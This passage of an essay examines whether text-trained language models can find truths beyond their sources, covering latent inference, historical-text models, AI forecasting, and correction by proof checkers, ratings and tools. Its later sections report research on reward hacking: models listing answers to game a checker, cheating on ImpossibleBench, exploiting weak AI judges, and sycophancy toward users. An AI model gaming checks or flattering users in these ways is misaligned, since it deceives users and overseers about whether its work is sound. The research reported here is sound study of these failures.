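They also proved that a model can beat all its sources when each is good at something different, for example if one player knows openings and another knows endgames. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources: removing errors, selecting the right expert, and *skill generalisation*. A sceptic would want evidence of skill generalisation, in which a model goes beyond what any of its experts could do.

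### Joining scattered hints

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn a fact that many documents imply together but none of them states. They gave five famous cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337", and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the renamed city's distance or direction from a city at least 2,000 km away that kept its real name. One gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 km. They made the distances slightly wrong so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had already memorised.

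A city's distance from Sydney places it somewhere on a circle on the globe. Its distance from a second city usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance usually leaves only one. No document stated that City 50337 was Paris.

The researchers trained ten models in this way and asked them to name the cities without writing out any reasoning. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use the answer. When asked to pick a food eaten in the unnamed city from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%. Memorising the distances would not have been enough for either task.

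The models might have recalled some of the distances and worked out the answer only when asked. To test something close to this, the researchers included up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that hadn't trained on them. The model essentially failed, so the inference probably happened during training.

In another of their experiments, the training text reported individual flips of a simulated coin that landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. A single flip gives almost no evidence about which coin it is, and telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' stated probabilities were often inaccurate, but they differed in the right direction. The researchers could tell from these answers which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4.

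The method was unreliable on harder problems. Models did poorly when the hidden pattern was a mixture of two arithmetic functions, and the wording of the question affected the results. Ordinary text also doesn't provide thousands of tidy measurements of one unnamed city. And the models relied on geographical facts they had already learned from text, such as where Sydney is and what people eat in France.

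Even so, the model did more than repeat its sources here. The background knowledge came from human testimony and the distances came from the researchers, but nobody gave the model the conclusion. A model might similarly combine a page about pressure and boiling with another about the air in La Paz to work out how water boils there, even if no page said so.

The same ability can also lead a model to false conclusions. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. The model began to act more generally as if it were in the nineteenth century. This inference is natural, since someone who uses those names probably lived then, but it gets the date wrong by more than a century.

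### Models trained only on old text

A commercial model's training text may run to trillions of tokens, so it is hard to be sure that a particular truth is missing from it. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1913 doesn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a finding that models told to forget later events behave differently from models that never learned of them. A model trained only on historical text "has no posterior knowledge to suppress", as Kocur (2026) writes in *Wieszcz-XIX*, which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1919. Such models are also the closest to text-only, because they have no images or tools.

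*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model trained mostly on books from Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, Talkie, trained on books, newspapers, patents and court cases. Luo's team asked both models about historical events. A model passed if it gave the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question.

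| | TypewriterLM | Talkie |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7.24 billion | 13 billion |
| Size of corpus | 54 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Cutoff | 1913 | End of 1930 |
| Events before the cutoff recalled | 6.2% | 34.5% |
| Events after the cutoff recalled | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The last row shows that the cutoffs mostly work, but some later information gets in. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt. That could have been a good guess, since he was governor of New York in 1930. But Talkie also named three laws he signed in 1933, which nobody could have guessed in 1930, though it misdated two to 1935. It can also give some accurate information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

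Such leaks can occur when libraries record the wrong date for a book, or when a modern editor adds an introduction and footnotes to an old one. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the catalogue had dated to the year the series began. Kocur found 13 scans from collections that hold modern editions, none of which could be identified by their recorded dates. Software that reads scanned pages can also insert modern facts by misreading the text.

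Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge Talkie's answers, and after this training an early version wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo's team tried to avoid such effects by limiting each example answer to words from the old passage it was based on, plus a few common words such as "the".

When text written after a model's cutoff date leaks into its training data, the model's knowledge of later events looks exactly like foresight. If a model trained on text up to 1913 described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the most likely explanation would be that its training data included a later magazine labeled with the wrong date.

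Both teams also measured the probability their models assigned to short descriptions of real events. For nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, Talkie's probabilities fell after 1930, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo's team found a similar fall in three historical-text models, while a modern Llama model assigned about the same probability to events from every period. These results confirm that the historical models lack knowledge of later events. They provide little evidence about whether the models could reason their way to new truths, since nothing written by 1930 settled who would win an election in 1960.

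The measure also doesn't separate surprising events from unfamiliar words. In otherwise matched sentences, surprisal for Kocur's largest model was about 3.1 bits per byte higher with later vocabulary than with vocabulary from its own period. A sentence about television would have high surprisal for a model from 1913 even if it reported nothing remarkable.

Inventions and discoveries make a fairer test, because they sometimes follow from what people already know. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether Talkie can arrive at Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, or the photocopying process patented in 1942. As of April 2026, they had no results.

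In one related test, the researchers showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in Python, a programming language from decades later, and gave them 100 attempts at each new program. The models did far worse than similar models trained on the web. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that moved each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus. The prompt contained most of the answer, but the model still had to work out that subtraction would undo the addition, in a notation that did not exist when its training text was written.

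For a more ambitious test, Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it the observations that led physicists to relativity and quantum theory. The model has only 3.29 billion weights, and when Luo's team gave it easy multiple-choice questions from school science, it got 36.7% right, compared with about 25% for guessing. If a model can barely do school science, its failure to reinvent modern physics is almost no evidence about the limits of learning from text. A success would also be hard to interpret, because whoever chooses the observations already knows which ones mattered.

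The larger historical models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Talkie scored 55.8% on those science questions and TypewriterLM 43.3%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either, scored 77.4%. The poor quality of old text is part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on pages read by ordinary scanning software learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70%.

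Asking these models to write may also understate what they have learned. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, used texts from 1831 to 1930 to test whether models can answer as people of that time would have. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to real period answers and to wrong ones. They could not compete with commercial models when they had to write their own answers. So a historical model might rate a new theory as more plausible than its rivals even if it could not produce the theory itself, and researchers could test this.

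### Forecasting events after training

The simplest way to rule out copying by a current model is to ask it about something that hasn't happened yet. Many early studies instead used questions whose answers were already known and tried to hide those answers from the model. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims from such studies that models match the best human forecasters, because information about the outcome often leaks to the model, as it did with Talkie and Roosevelt. Live contests avoid this problem.

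The forecasting website Metaculus runs a tournament in which ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots finished about 20 points per question behind the professionals. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points that summer, which is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Still, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

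The contest also shows the limits of averaging. A team of the ten best bots finished almost level with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind. If the weaker bots' errors had been independent, adding those bots should have done much less harm. Many bots probably run on the same few commercial models and make the same mistakes.

A second comparison uses *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute scores forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. In October 2025, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. A forecaster who always gave the actual outcome a probability of about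 68% would match the model's score, and one who always gave it about 72% would match the superforecasters' score. The institute expected models to catch up in late 2026.

They did so slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. These systems may use search and other tools. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information on each, and combines forecasts from several models.

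The evidence about models without search is older and much less favourable. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites a 2023 study in which single models without search forecast little better than chance. Current models reason far better, so the finding may no longer hold. But a model cannot work out by reasoning alone what has happened in an election campaign since its training text ended.

Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compares current AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus contest, where people and bots forecast in the same season and did about equally well.

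A more important objection is that a system could do well on some of the institute's questions by repeating the crowd's opinion, which is only another kind of testimony. These questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects what the bettors expect. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on these questions, and most of the forecasters had the market price to work from. None of them, including the superforecasters, reliably did better than the price.

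The institute's other questions come from regularly published data, such as share prices and economic statistics. Usually nobody has published a forecast for the exact figure, so a system has much less to copy. In preliminary results from July 2026, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on these questions. The institute considers the questions a weaker test of judgment, because they reward looking up past figures and working out how often something happens. But they are better evidence that a system can reach a conclusion no source stated, because only the past figures are testimony and the system has to work out the probability itself.

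### Passing on culture or finding things out

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues regard language models as a *cultural technology*, like writing, printing and libraries. On this view, the models pass on what people have already discovered. Children also learn from others, but they discover new things by acting on the world and seeing what happens.

In 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik supported this view with experiments on innovation. In one, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with drawing, but only the teapot works. Children and adults usually chose the useful object in problems like this, while language models did so less often. The models also had trouble working out unfamiliar causes and effects, such as which blocks make a toy machine light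 up. Young children can discover this by playing with the machine.

Those models date from 2023 or earlier. Repeating the teapot problem with a current model would prove little, because its training data probably includes discussions of the problem. Newer results count against the claim that models only pass on what people already know. GPT-3.5 identified Paris from distances, and AI forecasters now do about as well as professionals. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they seemed poor at producing new insights. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are close, and cites their solutions to important open problems in mathematics. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results support him.

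Gopnik's point about experiments is harder to answer with these results. The chess models learned from games that other people chose to play. A forecasting system can choose what to search for, but it can only find what people or instruments have already recorded. If Treutlein's models had been undecided between Paris and Brussels, an accurate distance from somewhere close to one of them would have helped most, but pretraining gives a model no way to request that measurement. A child with a toy machine can choose to test the block that would settle the question.

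## Correction by proofs, tests, tools and human ratings

A child can find out whether a block activates a toy machine by putting the block on it. A language model in pretraining learns only from what people wrote, but developers can add other signals later. A proof checker may reject a proof that a famous mathematician published, and a barometer reading may contradict a travel guide. These signals aren't testimony, but a signal can correct a belief only if it depends on the fact that the belief is about.

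### Training against a proof checker

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that someone has checked, usually with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Producing a formal proof used to take great effort. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

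A checker that can judge a finished proof can also help train a model. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, describe a common version of this training, known as training on *verifiable rewards*:

1. The model receives a theorem and writes several attempts at a proof.
2. Lean gives each attempt a score of 1 if the whole proof is correct and 0 otherwise.
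3. The training program compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It shifts the weights so that attempts with above-average scores become more probable and the others less probable.

The size and direction of the shift depend on

(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose Lean accepts one of four attempted proofs. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the accepted proof gets a normalized score of about 1.7 and each rejected one gets about −0.6. If Lean rejects all four, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from that theorem.

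Kim and Yun's own method also learns from failed proofs. Lean reports where a proof first goes wrong, so the method can score the steps before the mistake differently from those after it. With 64 attempts per problem, the method raised one model's success rate from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, but left it at about 19% on ProofNet, a set of university problems.

Pretraining makes a continuation more probable because somebody wrote it, while training against a checker makes it more probable because it passed the check, even if nobody has written it before. This difference matters most for errors that many writers share. Krestnikov's models did not favor the truth over a consistent false rule that was equally common in their training text. A checker would reject every answer that followed the false rule, however common the rule was.

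A computer can check a proof without perception, because a proof's validity depends only on its definitions, its axioms and the rules of logic, all of which the computer has. It can check code in a similar way, by running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. These tests show what the program does, but only on the inputs that somebody thought to include.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

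A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as a cube, in any number of dimensions. Any two corners of a cube are connected by a path of at most three edges. Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough for a polytope with n sides in d dimensions, which for the cube gives 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010. His result left open the weaker *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, that the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n and d.

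The mathematician Gil Kalai reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the conjecture on 24 November 2026. Kalai had led an online group that tried to settle the question in 2010. According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, some researchers in the field expected the conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most wouldn't have bet either way, so reading what experts thought would not have given a model the answer.

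Huiberts had not looked at the proof when she wrote this, but she believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. She didn't have to trust the judgment of whoever or whatever produced the proof. A future model that reads about the disproof will have weaker grounds for believing it unless it also checks the proof, because otherwise it will have only other people's word that Lean accepted the proof.

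The result is strong evidence that AI systems can do more than pass on what people already know, but it isn't evidence that they can discover physical facts without observation. Nobody could have seen the shapes in the proof. The smallest has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to a figure Huiberts got from an AI.

Her account also shows a limit of mathematical proof. The *simplex method* is a standard way to find the best plan under many constraints, and its textbook form moves from corner to corner of a polytope. The disproof means that this version can't always finish in polynomial time. But the software used in practice relies on rounding and on small changes to the numbers, so Huiberts thinks the disproof has little practical relevance. To learn how long a program takes on a particular company's timetable, somebody has to run it.

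The boiling point of water raises the same problem. A standard approximation relates the boiling point T, in kelvin, to the air pressure p, in kilopascals:

1/T = 1/373.15 − 0.000204 × ln(p/101.3)

At 65 kilopascals, roughly the pressure in La Paz, the formula for water's boiling point gives about 88 °C. If someone enters 75 by mistake, it gives about 92 °C. A checker would accept both calculations because the arithmetic is correct. Only a barometer reading, or someone's report of one, can show which pressure is right.

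### What the checker leaves unchecked

Even in mathematics, someone has to make sure the computer checked the intended theorem. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the code also covers a = b = c = 0, for which the equation holds. The coded statement is therefore false, although Lean accepts it as well-formed.

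A proof can also be correct but establish less than readers assume. In October 2026, before the Hirsch paper, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One example from Xena is a paper on a conjecture open since 1960, whose Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

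An expert can usually find such mismatches by reading the statement, but may have to read thousands of lines of definitions to do so. Lean can verify that a theorem follows from a definition of "polytope", but not that the definition matches what mathematicians mean by the word. Lean has also had at least one bug that affected its soundness, though Xena still regards Lean code as important evidence once people have made the necessary checks.

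A model in training can learn to exploit what a checker misses. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that described the cars of several trains, labelled each train as eastbound or westbound, and asked for a rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A checker that tests only whether a rule gives the right labels will also accept a list of the answers, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound".

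To catch answers that listed individual trains or cars instead of giving a general rule, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked each answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions "train 0" fails because no train has that name anymore. Some of the lists looked like general rules. GPT-5-mini answered with a list 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not been trained on verifiable rewards, never did.

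Those models differ from GPT-5-mini in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of the same model with different checkers. The copy trained with the label-only checker increasingly gave answers that failed after renaming, while the copy whose checker included the renaming almost never gave such answers. This is good evidence that the checker caused the behaviour, though only for one kind of puzzle.

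Everything in the lists is true of the trains in the puzzle, but the lists give no prediction about the next train, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model has found the rule.

Cheating on code is easier to recognise. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) consists of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The leading models at the time often passed, and stronger models generally cheated more.

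*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared checkers that were too generous with ones that were too strict. As the checkers' errors increased, the damage to training grew 2.3 times as steeply with the generous ones. One plausible reason is that a strict checker wastes some good answers, while a generous one rewards bad answers, which teaches the model to produce more of them.

### Human ratings and sycophancy

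No checker exists for most questions people ask, so developers rely heavily on ratings and on a second model that learns to predict them. The standard method sets the difference between two answers' scores by how often raters prefer one to the other, without checking whether either is true. If 70% of raters prefer one answer, the model learns to score that answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

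Reynolds points out that what raters approve of is itself a fact about the world, and a model can learn it very accurately. He calls *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, a clean case of accurately tracking the wrong target. Suppose a user insists that water boils at 100 °C in La Paz, and the model agrees because raters have rewarded agreement. If the user had insisted on 87 °C, the model would have agreed too. If La Paz had been at sea level and the user had kept the same opinion, the model's answer would not have changed. In Nozick's sense, the answer is sensitive to the user's opinion but not to the boiling point.

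In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much approval can differ from quality, using AI judges in place of human raters. The researchers trained models on medical and science questions. They had a judge mark each answer against a list of criteria and a reference panel mark the answers as well. A cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority 76–82% of the time, and a more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B, did so 92% of the time.

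When the weaker judge supplied the training signal, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Much of the apparent improvement was therefore only in getting high scores from that judge. The stronger judge reduced the problem, but throughout training it still gave credit for some criteria that the panel thought the answers had not met. These results don't directly measure sycophancy towards people, but a human rater who is right 80% of the time would presumably make mistakes that a model could exploit in a similar way.

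In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, however, imperfect judges, including one language model, did no harm as long as they ranked the answers in the right order. A rater who scores every answer too high can therefore still teach a model to prefer the truth. The harm comes when a rater ranks a false answer above a true one, which may happen if the false answer is more confident or more flattering.

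Reynolds accepts that ratings can correct factual errors when the raters' judgments depend on the facts, for example because they consulted records or saw what happened when someone followed the advice. These raters pass on corrections from another source, which a rater who merely likes the answer can't do. We therefore can't infer much about a model's accuracy from how much post-training it has had unless we also know what the rewards depended on.

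### Training for consistency without labels

Developers can also try to improve a model's accuracy without a checker or raters by making its answers consistent with each other, because when answers conflict, at least one must be wrong.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does this with labels such as "true" and "false" that the model produces itself. The pretrained model first labels a large set of claims. A program then looks for contradictions and replaces them with the most probable consistent labels. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 70% to the claim that water boils at a lower temperature in La Paz than at sea level, and 60% to the claim that it boils at a higher temperature there. Both can't be true. If we treat the two judgments as independent, these are the consistent options:

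| Labels | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Lower" true, "higher" false | 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.28 |
| "Lower" false, "higher" true | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Both false | 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.12 |

The program would keep "lower". It then divides the claims into several groups, keeping claims that could contradict each other together. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups, and that copy relabels the group it hasn't seen. If the model has labelled most claims about mountains and air pressure correctly, those labels should help a copy correct a mistake about La Paz. After several rounds, the developers have a set of labels to train on without anyone looking up an answer.

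*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that methods of this kind have matched the accuracy of training on correct labels. The paper attributes this to supervision already present in the pretrained model. Pretraining made some sets of answers more probable than others, and the search for consistency brings out those differences. If that is right, the method makes better use of what a model learned from text but adds no new evidence about the world.

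A simpler consistency check is to ask a model each question twice. When Kalai and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers, but the remaining wrong answers were consistent.

This is an old objection to treating coherence as a test of truth. Reynolds cites Bertrand Russell, who pointed out in 1907 that a false proposition can fit with a suitable set of others. Krestnikov's altered Wikipedia, which replaces France with Japan throughout, is a modern example. Its paragraphs still agreed with one another, and models trained on both versions did not prefer the originals. Making the labels more consistent would presumably push such a model towards one version, but the method doesn't ensure that it would be the true one. Consistency helps when a model's errors are scattered and most of its related beliefs are right.

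### Search, instruments and running code

After training ends, a developer can keep correcting a system by connecting it to something that changes when the facts change.

Search connects it to records. If a prime minister resigned this morning, an assistant can read about it tonight. The gain depends on whether anyone has published the fact and whether the search finds it. Suppose a search returns a page with the right answer with probability r, the model uses that page correctly with probability f, and it answers correctly from memory with probability m when the search finds nothing useful. Its accuracy is

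rf + (1 − r)m

If the model gets a published but obscure fact right half the time, m is 0.5. With an r of 0.9 and an f of 0.95, search raises accuracy from 50% to about 91%. For the temperature of the water in somebody's kettle, r is 0 and search adds nothing. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out searches that return a false page, which can lower accuracy. Slocum and colleagues' original model gave up real knowledge when a simulated search contradicted it.

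Real comparisons with and without search are harder to interpret. The forecasting systems that caught up with superforecasters in 2026 may use search, but the models themselves had also improved greatly since the 2023 study of forecasting without it, so search can't explain all of the improvement. Reynolds cites a 2021 finding that looking up documents reduced invented claims in conversation, but warns against treating it as evidence about anything except access to records. A search can also fail without appearing to, by returning an outdated page, half of a document, or a passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

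Running code provides a different kind of correction. A model that writes a program without running it can't learn that the program fails. If it can run the program, it can read the error message, change the code and try again. This works well when the tests are sound. But if the same model wrote the tests and misunderstood the task, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding. Then the check isn't independent, and independence is one of Reynolds's five conditions for correction.

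Instruments help with facts that nobody has written down. A barometer in La Paz would let an assistant calculate how water's boiling point there today differs from the usual one. A camera would help less, since a picture of a kettle can show that the water is bubbling but not how hot it is, unless a thermometer is in view. Robots can also learn from the results of their actions. If a robot breaks a glass, the failure is immediate and fairly easy to trace to what it did, whereas a chatbot that gives bad advice may never get feedback on it.

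### When a system stops being text-only

A system can receive all its input as text and still get information from more than what people have written. A barometer reading reaches a language model as a few characters, just as a sentence from a book does, but those characters depend on the air pressure. Web search gives the model new testimony but usually no other kind of contact with the world, because people wrote most of the pages it finds.

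It is sensible to stop calling a system text-only once something other than human writing starts to determine what it learns or receives. By that standard, a model trained against the Lean proof checker is no longer text-only, even though it has no senses. The same is true of a model trained on human ratings, but the ratings add information about the raters. A system with a barometer also receives more than text, and its readings are relevant to the La Paz example.

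Correction takes a model beyond training on human text alone, but only for the beliefs that are tested. Training against a proof checker doesn't test what a model has read about the altitude of La Paz, and a barometer doesn't test its beliefs about the history of Bolivia. For beliefs that no checker, instrument or informed rater has tested, the question remains whether training on human text alone can make them grounded and truth-tracking.

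Even an answer that uses an instrument can depend partly on claims learned from text. Suppose a model reads a pressure of 65 kilopascals from a barometer and reports that water will boil at about 88 °C. The pressure came from the barometer, but the model learned from text that pressure affects boiling, and probably learned the formula from text too. If the formula were wrong, an accurate barometer would not reveal it. Somebody would have to measure the temperature of the boiling water and give the model the reading.
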